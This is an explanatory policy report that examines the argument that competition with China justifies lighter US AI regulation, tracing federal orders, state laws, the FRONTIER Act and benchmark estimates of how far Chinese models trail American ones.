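# Does competition with China justify lighter AI regulation in the United States?

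## The argument and the terms it uses

On May 21, 2026, President Donald Trump called off the signing of an executive order on artificial intelligence (AI) a few hours before the White House ceremony. According to one insider, the order would have set up a voluntary framework under which companies would let the federal government examine the most advanced AI systems for national security risks before their public release. Trump said he disliked parts of the text. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and everybody else, and that he would not sign a measure that might "get in the way of that lead" (Los Angeles Times, *Trump calls off AI executive order*, 2026).

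The cancelled order would have placed a light burden on developers, at least on paper. They would have shared new models with the government between 14 and 90 days before release, according to New York Times reporting summarized in Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026). Federal agencies would have used that time to look for dangers to banks, utilities and other critical systems. The Commerce Department had already announced agreements that month to evaluate models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. Still, Trump feared that more oversight could become a "blocker". Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University, told reporters that testing the most capable models was a reasonable idea but could slow developers a great deal if it took too long. About two weeks later, Trump signed a slimmer order with a period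 of 30 days instead of 90, as Sheehan notes in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (2026).

The reasoning behind the cancellation is the competition argument: the claim that the United States must regulate AI lightly because heavier rules would cost it its lead over China. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls competition with China the constant refrain of those who oppose AI regulation. Members of both parties and industry lobbyists speak in the same terms. (Federal documents may soon use another word for the technology itself. An order of September 29, 2026 made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI, as Compton reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).)

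### The five premises

Politicians usually give the argument in a sentence or two. Spelled out, it has five premises:

1. The American lead is narrow.
2. Regulation would slow American developers enough to matter.
3. China would not be slowed, by its own rules or by an American slowdown.
4. No other policy would protect the lead at lower cost.
5. Losing the lead would be worse than the harms the rules prevent.

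Prominent figures have stated most of these premises. On the first, David Sacks, who was the White House "AI czar" until May 2026, puts the lead at six to nine months. Senator Ted Cruz gave the second when he announced a hearing in May 2025, saying that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it and not to "saddle AI developers with European style regulations". On the third, Sacks said in a September 2026 interview, which CBS News published as *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the Chinese "will race ahead" if American companies paused all development. On the fifth, Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, quote Senator Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, who warned that a country behind on AI would fall behind in everything else. They also quote Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who said outright that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect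 alignment (the fit between what an AI system does and what people intend). None of these remarks contains the fourth premise, but the argument depends on it too.

Suppose the United States now leads by *L* months, a rule delays American developers by *d* months, and Chinese developers lose *c* months over the same period, either because of Chinese rules or because they have less American work to learn from. The lead is then *L* − *d* + *c*. If *L* is much larger than *d*, the United States stays ahead even if its lead shrinks. If *c* is about as large as *d*, the lead barely changes. So the first three premises must all be true for the argument to work, and calling the lead "narrow" means little without specifying the rule and the delay it causes.

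This calculation uses Sacks's lead of six to nine months and sets *c* at zero, the assumption most favorable to the competition argument. A 30-day hold on every new model would leave a lead of five to eight months in released products, and the 90-day hold in the cancelled draft would leave three to six. The hold shortens the lead only once, because a developer can train its next model while the government holds the last one. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* makes the related point that holding models back for testing does not slow the growth of capabilities inside the companies. The calculation does not cover a licensing system that stopped work until an agency gave its approval, or the burden of staffing, paperwork and legal uncertainty.

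Even if the rule would shrink the lead to almost nothing, the government might win back the lost months some other way, such as by making it harder for Chinese companies to obtain chips, and then it could keep the rule. A defender of the competition argument could reasonably reply that tighter chip controls and lighter rules together would give a longer lead than the controls alone. But that reply depends on the fifth premise, because it assumes that the extra months are worth more than whatever the rule would have prevented. Somebody has to compare the harm of losing those months with the harm of going without the rule. People also disagree about what "losing" would mean. Arbel and Tokson hold that the contest has no finish line. Anthropic is an American AI company that badly wants the United States to stay ahead, and its paper *2028* (2026) agrees with Arbel and Tokson on little else, but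 it also holds that there is no finish line.

The conclusion needs all five premises, so a critic has to refute only one, and critics choose different ones. Sheehan points to China's own record of regulation. Astral Codex Ten's 2025 essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* disputes the size of the delay and criticizes the neglect of chip policy. Arbel and Tokson mostly dispute the value of winning. Refuting a premise does not show that any particular rule is good, though. A rule can be useless even if it doesn't slow the United States in its competition with China, and Sheehan himself thinks there are plenty of bad ideas for AI regulation.

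### "We are ahead" and "we are barely ahead"

The argument has two versions, which are in tension. Trump argues that the United States is ahead, so nobody should interfere. When a reporter asked him in September 2026 whether the industry should slow down or face regulation, he repeated that the United States leads and said he wants to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", as ABC News reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Sacks argues that the United States is barely ahead. "We're only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts," he said in June 2026, as Fox Business reported in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. He was warning against an "FDA for AI", an agency whose approval AI models would need, as medicines need approval from the Food and Drug Administration.

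Trump's version omits the first premise. By itself, a comfortable lead is a reason to think that the country can adopt a rule without losing that lead, so his version needs a further claim, perhaps that light regulation produced the lead. Sacks's version doesn't need a further claim, but it depends on a number that other people can measure, and the number he gives has changed.

Sacks made his earlier estimate amid the shock over R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem in intermediate steps before it answers. The American company OpenAI had introduced this type of model with o1 only four months earlier. A company that most people had never heard of had apparently caught up with the newest American technique, and the chip designer Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss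 in US stock market history, as 80,000 Hours recounts in *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Sacks judged R1 "basically comparable" to o1 and put the American lead at three to six months, as Fox News reported in *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*.

By his count, the lead grew between early 2025 and June 2026, but his advice stayed the same. That is not necessarily inconsistent, because a nine-month lead is still short, but it raises the question of how long a lead would be enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian put that question to people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead, and none of them had a clear answer. Her evidence is a handful of conversations, not a survey, but neither Trump nor Sacks names a figure either, so the competition argument applies however long the lead is.

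People also cite the lead to support the opposite conclusion. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues for "pacing", which means slowing frontier model development so that safety work can keep up. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) treats a large lead over China as what makes pacing possible.

### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at a given date. It begins as a network of simple calculations governed by a huge number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. In pre-training, developers run enormous quantities of text, mostly from the internet, through the network and have it predict each next fragment. After each batch of text, software adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. In post-training, developers use narrower material, such as specialized data and practice environments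 where software can score the model's attempts, to train the model to follow instructions, write programs and reason at length. Developers have shifted computing power from pre-training to post-training. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026, while pre-training's share would fall from 67% to 7%.

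Both stages run on large numbers of specialized chips in data centers. The computing power used to train and run AI models is called compute, and it depends mainly on the number and quality of advanced chips. Developers use compute to train models, to run the experiments that lead to better training methods, and to answer customers' requests, which is called inference. Anthropic says that most past gains in capability came simply from using more compute, though it has an interest in saying so because it competes with Chinese developers and campaigns for chip controls. Astral Codex Ten, which argues against the competition argument, also thinks compute is the main factor in how good a model is.

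There are two ways to measure who is ahead. The compute lead is American compute divided by Chinese compute. The model lead is a length of time. If the best Chinese model today scores what the best American model scored six months ago, the model lead is six months. A large compute lead can go with a small model lead, because ideas spread more easily than chips. One way they spread is distillation, in which a developer puts millions of questions to a stronger model, records the answers and trains its own model to imitate them. Distillation is a form of fast-following, which means catching up cheaply by using what the leader has already shown to work. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after the cyclist who rides in another's slipstream, and counts published research, leaked ideas and theft among its channels.

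Some developers also release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Most of the leading Chinese companies have released their best models this way, according to 80,000 Hours, although Anthropic sees signs that they have begun to withhold them. Open release matters to the regulation debate because it is hard to undo. Anyone who has the parameters can remove the developer's safeguards, and rules on the original developer don't apply to copies that other people hold.

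Astral Codex Ten divides the competition into three layers: compute, the models that companies use compute to train, and applications, meaning what businesses, schools, factories and armed forces do with the models. According to its 2025 essay, the United States was far ahead in compute, and its position in models followed from this. China had its best chance in applications, where it could put slightly weaker models to work faster in manufacturing, robots and drones. Anthropic instead counts four fronts: the capability of models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and a country's political stability through the economic change, with compute as an input to all four. The three layers are more useful for judging regulation because most rules mainly affect one layer.

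### Which rules the argument reaches

Duties on frontier developers apply at the model layer. The main American examples are California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. According to Astral Codex Ten, they require the largest companies to publish a safety policy, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties or cripple infrastructure, report dangerous results to the government, and not retaliate against whistleblowers. If all five premises hold, the competition argument applies here, and it is stronger the more time a duty takes. It is a strong argument against requiring approval before release, but a weak one against requiring companies to publish a document.

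Colorado's AI Act, as the legislature passed it in 2024, put duties on those who use AI in decisions about people, such as employers, schools and hospitals. They would have to assess their systems every year for discrimination, tell the people affected that AI was involved, and let them appeal. Such duties do little to slow the training of the next model. The competition argument covers them only if its premises concern a lead in adopting AI applications rather than a lead in capability. That version of the argument isn't far-fetched. Astral Codex Ten dismisses the worry about SB 53 but takes it seriously for Colorado, because the costs fall on small organizations and because China is strongest in applications.

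Anyone who believes that every month counts in the competition with China has a reason to want stricter, rather than lighter, export controls. These are American rules that restrict the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. They also burden American companies, especially Nvidia, but their purpose is to slow China down. Washington had tightened them again by December 2026, and the president of Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, told analysts that training of its models would slow, as the Hindustan Times reported in *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

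"Lighter regulation" also has more than one meaning. It can mean repealing rules, declining to make them, or using federal law to block state rules, which is called preemption. A lobbyist quoted by Arbel and Tokson complained that a "fractured, state-by-state system" would slow the country down in its race with China. A single strict federal law would answer that complaint, since the objection is to having many different laws. Dean Ball, a lead author of the Trump administration's AI policy road map, proposed a federal bill roughly like this, combining preemption with much the same duties on developers as SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

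## How the argument has been used in American policy since 2025

The competition argument shaped federal policy from the first week of Trump's second term, a few days before DeepSeek's R1 unsettled the stock market. On January 20, 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". The order made "global AI dominance" the aim of federal policy, though it did not mention China by name. It also directed agencies to undo any actions taken under Biden's order that stood in the way of that aim, and gave Trump's staff 180 days to write an action plan.

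Vice President JD Vance defended the policy on February 11 at an international AI summit in Paris. He told the other governments that he had come to talk about opportunity and that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". He warned that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and he directed most of his criticism at European rules. He discussed China as a seller of technology, warning against cheap, subsidized products from authoritarian states and giving surveillance cameras and 5G equipment as examples. He said very little about how narrow the American lead in AI was.

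OpenAI made the point about the lead a month later, in its comments to the White House for the action plan. It wrote that DeepSeek showed the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing". It asked for a voluntary partnership with the federal government and for relief from state laws, which it said would benefit China by burdening American companies. It gave much the same reason for wanting to train its models on copyrighted material. OpenAI stated the argument more fully than Trump or Vance had, but it would have gained from every one of its requests.

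### The moratorium on state laws

Senator Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, held a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race" on May 8, 2025. His best evidence was that the United States left the internet mostly alone in the 1990s while Europe regulated it, and American companies came to dominate the industry. Europe also had less venture capital and a more divided market, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the rules. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified that American models were the best in the world but not ahead by a huge amount of time. He said it would be "disastrous" to require companies to get government approval before releasing powerful models, though two years earlier he had recommended a federal licensing agency to a different Senate committee. He also found it hard to imagine complying with fifty different sets of state rules, and Congress acted on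 that complaint first.

Later in May, House Republicans passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters of such a ban argued that companies needed freedom from oversight to grow fast enough to beat China, according to Dorsey's summary of their case in *You Don’t Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild* (2025). In the Senate, Cruz made the ban a condition for receiving federal broadband money. Republicans then split over child safety, protections for artists and states' rights, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the measure.

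The tally makes the defeat look larger than it was, because Cruz himself voted to strike the moratorium after a compromise collapsed. Still, arguments about competition with China had not kept a Republican majority united behind removing state rules without replacing them.

Three weeks later the White House published its action plan, also titled "Winning the Race". It recommended that agencies consider a state's AI rules when they hand out federal money, but said that Washington should not interfere with prudent state laws. It also recommended that CAISI, the Commerce Department's center for testing AI models, evaluate frontier systems for national security risks. So by the summer of 2025 the administration was using the race with China to justify some government testing as well as lighter rules.

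### The executive campaign against state laws

Supporters of preemption tried again through the annual defense bill and failed, according to Tech Times's *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Trump then acted without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, he described a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI and wrote that American companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" to win it. The order set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband program, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

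A president can't repeal a state law by executive order. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, made this objection within days, and the group repeated it at each later step, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). On March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On July 1, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement under which federal rules would override laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict. Congress had still not passed a statute by the end of November.

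Federal pressure had some influence on the states. On February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to the leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to an AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative. The bill would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It had cleared a House committee without dissent, but died in the Senate after the letter. Fiefia unseated a sitting state senator in the June primary with 69.5% of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In May, Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law based on notices, before any court had ruled on the suits that the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI had brought against the original. Colorado's legislators may have had their own reasons, so the timing doesn't prove that federal pressure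 caused the change.

### The testing order of June 2026

In the spring of 2026 the administration changed its tone. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI dates the change to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that officials had previously spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security, and dealt with the subject mainly by trying to preempt state safety laws. After the announcement, several agencies negotiated for weeks over an order on testing. Fortune (2026) reported that at least two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, indicated that they favored it.

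The cancelled signing of May 21 is the clearest case of the competition argument changing a decision. Trump gave China as his reason, and in the same remarks he called the American lead "very substantial", according to Mitchell's *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats* (2026). But Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and David Sacks had also reportedly pressed him overnight to drop the order, and Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted", meaning people who expect AI to end in catastrophe, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). Musk publicly denied pushing for the delay, as PYMNTS noted. Some of the people who spoke to Nextgov for *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said the signing was postponed because several of the invited chief executives couldn't come.

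Trump signed the order privately on June 2. In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the lobbying firm BGR identified only two notable changes from the draft. The final order shortened the period to 30 days (some in the industry had wanted 14) and added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials whom the agencies must consult. Sean Cooksey, a BGR director and former counsel to Vance, called the shorter period a minor win for Sacks, who had delayed the order but then saw Trump sign "practically the same document".

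Under the official text of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, whom the government helps to choose. Public release could come later still. Sheehan, like much of the press, wrongly describes the program as testing models thirty days before their public release. The order compels nobody to take part, and it bars agencies from reading it as authority for mandatory licensing or approval before release. The May draft contained the same bar. A developer in a hurry can therefore decline, so the order by itself does not slow the country down.

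In the order's opening sentence, Trump also attributes American leadership to the industry's talent and to the fact that "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". His version of the argument depends on this claim, but the order gives no evidence for it and does not name China.

Opponents of the order also feared that its voluntary program would become mandatory, as Cooksey reports, and this was a better objection than the one about the 90 days. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the order's "voluntarism" a fiction and warned that open-ended orders give officials more ways to control how companies develop AI. A bill introduced on November 10 by Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, gives these opponents some support. It would require developers to submit powerful models to the National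 Security Agency for a 30-day review before release, which could be extended by another 30 days. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing a model, but could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. It is only a bill, but it uses the same 30-day period as Trump's order and would make participation mandatory.

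Gottheimer is no dove on China. He announced the testing bill together with another that would keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices.

### The FRONTIER Act

Two days after Trump signed the testing order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required the largest developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and hire licensed auditors every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). It also would have placed a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI models, though states could still regulate how people use AI.

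Few people were satisfied with the draft. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project complained in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the draft replaced "a state floor with a federal ceiling". On June 16, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter against the freeze. Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged it harmful on balance because it displaced so much state law.

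The sponsors rewrote the part on frontier models in seven weeks and introduced it on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. As set out in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and their duties grow with size:

| Developer | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | Publish a report on a new model's capabilities and risks by the time of release; report critical safety incidents |
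| Large: revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in three years | Also publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks; undergo a yearly independent audit |
| Very large: revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development in three years | Also give a licensed outside organization continuous access to check whether its safeguards are adequate |

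The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only on a new finding. This power comes closer than anything else in the bill to the delay that the competition argument warns about, because it could stop training as well as release. But it would apply only in emergencies, so it would not delay a developer whose models never triggered it.

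Section 9, the preemption clause, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk from frontier models, outside audits, and incident reporting. Trahan's office says the clause targets California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315. It would not preempt general laws, rules for those who use AI, or protections for minors. The clause is much narrower than the June freeze but may last longer, because the freeze would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed it, and the July summary gives no end date.

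The sponsors presented the bill as a way to help the United States win the competition over AI. In a press release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte promised that it would keep the country the global leader in AI. Trahan said it would protect the public "without slowing the innovation that keeps America competitive". Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, went further and said innovation and guardrails were both "necessary to stay ahead of our adversaries". A year earlier, supporters of the moratorium had cited the rivalry with China as a reason to have no state AI rules, and now two Republicans were citing it in favor of mandatory audits. The bill also won over some earlier critics. In *What They’re Saying*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Bullock calls it "by far the best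 AI safety bill ever introduced", although he expected it to be hard to pass.

The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it as pending there in September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped that month for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December on a combined package. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, told the same conference that competition with China is the argument he hears against safety rules. He had just joined 106 other Democrats in asking the Speaker to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards.

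Then Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. On November 19 Trahan released a new outline that changes the preemption clause to what she calls "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Politico reported that her revision would also expand incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and she may go ahead without him (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

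At the start of December, the bill was still under revision in the House, and Trahan had not released the full new text. If the outgoing Congress doesn't pass it, the bill will lapse in January and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. A Democratic House could pass a stricter version, but that version would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Democrats hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, well short of two-thirds. At a Washington panel on December 1, neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive AI law within a year, as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

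### One national rulebook or fewer rules

Much of this history mixes two separate demands that a company might make, one for a single set of rules and the other for fewer rules. The White House asked for both in March 2026 with its "minimally burdensome national standard". The ten-year moratorium would also have delivered both, since states could not have enforced AI rules and Congress had made none, leaving the same lack of rules nationwide.

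There is a good case for uniform national rules, and it would hold even if Chinese developers were ten years behind. Matt Schruers heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies. At the December panel he gave the example of state laws that require companies to verify users' ages while other provisions restrict the personal information they could use to do it. States may also define AI products differently, which leaves developers unsure which rules cover them. He argued that small companies suffer most and that some may pull out of states where compliance is too hard. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. "Preemption for its own sake is not really an objective," Schruers said. He wants a "harmonized national approach".

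OpenAI now appears willing to accept a single national law even if it is strict. In 2025 it asked for a voluntary national framework and protection from state laws. In September 2026 it called for mandatory national safety rules, as Reuters reported, and it backs the FRONTIER Act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Trump did not make the same shift. Later that month he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News, which is an argument about speed rather than about how many sets of rules companies face.

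Some conservatives also want Congress to pass national AI standards before it overrides conflicting state laws. Dorsey, writing for the Heritage Foundation, accepts that the United States must beat China but sees this as a reason for more federal regulation. She argues that overriding state laws without setting federal standards would make winning harder because Americans would be slower to adopt AI. China's government can order people to use AI, she says, but Americans have to want to, and only 39% of them see AI products as more beneficial than harmful, compared with 83% of people in China. She also cites surveys by the accounting firm KPMG in which most people said they would trust AI more if laws governed it. Survey answers about trust are weak evidence of what people will buy or use, so her prediction that regulation would speed adoption remains a guess.

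Governors of both parties would divide AI regulation differently between Washington and the states. On November 22, 2026, the National Governors Association asked Congress for a national framework in which the federal government oversees national and international risks, while states keep their authority to protect consumers, workers and children, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Fiefia would similarly leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep deepfakes, fraud and children's safety for the states. Under this division, the competition argument against state laws is much weaker, because the rules most likely to slow a frontier developer would be federal.

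Trahan's floor would test whether the industry wants uniform rules or fewer rules. A developer that sells one model nationwide would probably build to the strictest state's standard, so in practice it might follow a single rulebook written by California or New York. That would do little for someone who wants fewer rules. It would not fully satisfy Schruers either, because two states could make contradictory demands that both count as more protective than the federal law. Butler argues that ordinary legal doctrine can settle direct conflicts between a strong federal law and a state's, but that doesn't help a company caught between two states.

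## How far Chinese models trail American ones

The competition argument assumes that the American lead is narrow, which is roughly true for models. Most tests of general capability since the start of 2025 have put the best released Chinese model four to eight months behind the best released American one, so Sacks's figure of six to nine months is a little high but not unreasonable. Some published estimates are as low as a few weeks, mostly because they are based on tests of different skills or convert scores into time differently.

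### R1 and its price

When DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, it was close to the American frontier on exam questions but far behind on longer practical work. CAISI, the U.S. government's AI testing center, later compared it with OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out about seven months after R1. R1 scored 87.5% to GPT-5's 89.8% on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, but 25.4% to GPT-5's 63% on SWE-Bench Verified, where a model has to fix real software bugs. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. That is probably an exaggeration, but the software scores may explain why R1 disappointed people who tried to use it for such work.

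Much of the shock over R1 came from press reports that DeepSeek had built it for less than $6 million. The figure is from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model it turned into R1. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours of computing on Nvidia H800 chips by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. DeepSeek stated that this covered only V3's final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also excluded salaries and the price of buying the chips. In September 2025, DeepSeek published a separate figure of about $294,000 for turning V3 into R1, which again counted only chip hours.

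The final training runs for both DeepSeek models together cost about $5.9 million. That figure should be compared with the cost of one American training run, not an American company's whole budget. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions of dollars training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024. DeepSeek's training was several times cheaper, but it took place later, when better methods had lowered everyone's costs. The figure was evidence of good engineering, but it didn't show that a newcomer could reach the frontier for $6 million. SemiAnalysis estimated at the time that DeepSeek's servers alone had cost about $1.6 billion.

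### Epoch's index

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, has the longest record of the gap. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of questions and tasks) into a single score. Epoch estimates how difficult each benchmark is and how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones, so it can place models on one scale even if they weren't all tested on the same benchmarks.

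Epoch converts scores into time by taking the best Chinese score on a given day and counting how long ago the best American score was last no higher. It treats scores within one point as equal. By this method, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The gap was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 14 months earlier.

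R1 scored about 139 on the index, about three points below the full version of o1. By the autumn of 2025, models from several Chinese companies were scoring about 145. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145.3, Kimi K2 Thinking from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI scored 145.1, and DeepSeek's V3.2, released on December 1, scored 144.6. The margins of error are several points wide, so the three companies can't be ranked by these scores, but the results show that DeepSeek had capable rivals in China.

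The three Chinese models don't show that China was catching up. None surpassed OpenAI's o3, which had scored about 147 in April, so by Epoch's method China trailed by about seven and a half months when V3.2 came out. CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1 from August. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, both models solved 40%, while GPT-5 solved 73.5%.

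The lag may have shortened in 2026. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch notes that this gap looks similar to the one between Chinese and American models because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight.

The same comparison also gives an average gap of 8 points, which suggests a longer lag. Epoch AI calculates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points take about seven months. Both results can be right, because the four months measure how recently the American frontier was where the open models are now, while the 8 points measure how much ground those models have to make up. If an American company makes a big jump today, Chinese models that had matched the old American score fall many points behind at once, but their lag in months has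 only just begun.

### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026 and said it was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had come out roughly two months earlier. CAISI (2026) ran nine benchmarks of its own choosing and concluded that V4 performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

CAISI borrowed its method from school testing. It treats each AI model as a student and each task as an exam question. A model has an ability *θ*, a task has a difficulty *δ*, and the chance that the model solves the task is the logistic function of the difference:

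*p* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*θ* − *δ*)</sup>)

The function converts the difference between a model's ability and a task's difficulty into a probability of success, which is one half when the two are equal. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then rescales the abilities so that every additional 200 points triples the odds of success (the chance of solving a task divided by the chance of failing it). The ratio of two models' odds on the same task depends only on their difference in ability, because the task's difficulty cancels out.

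CAISI put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1260 and V4 at 800. Every 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task, so the 460-point gap gives GPT-5.5 about 12.5 times V4's odds. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time, and on one that V4 solves 10% of the time, about 58%. On an easy task that V4 solves 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 99% of the time, so a test made of easy tasks will show a much smaller gap.

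The individual results fit this pattern:

| Benchmark | What the model does | GPT-5.5 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Difficult science questions | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixes faults in real software | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (not public) | Finds the rule behind abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench (not public) | Rewrites programs in another language | 78% | 44% |
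| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |

V4 did worst on the tests that DeepSeek had not reported. The tasks in two of these, ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench, are not public, so a developer can't easily train on them. DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks was not necessarily dishonest, since any company prefers tests on which its model does well. CAISI says it committed to its list of tests before seeing the results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly.

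The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* noted that CAISI's chart showed the gap widening while the independent Artificial Analysis index showed it holding steady, and that CAISI probably has a political agenda. That suspicion has some basis. When CAISI published its first tests of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and credited Trump's action plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Still, it isn't obvious which result the administration would want, since a wide gap supports its claim to leadership and a narrow one supports its case against regulation.

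There are technical objections too. CAISI gives each of its five subjects equal weight, so hacking counts for a fifth of the total, and it estimated V4's hacking score from only some of the tasks. A single ability score also hides how uneven V4's results were, since it was level with the frontier in mathematics and far behind it elsewhere. And outsiders can't check results on a private test.

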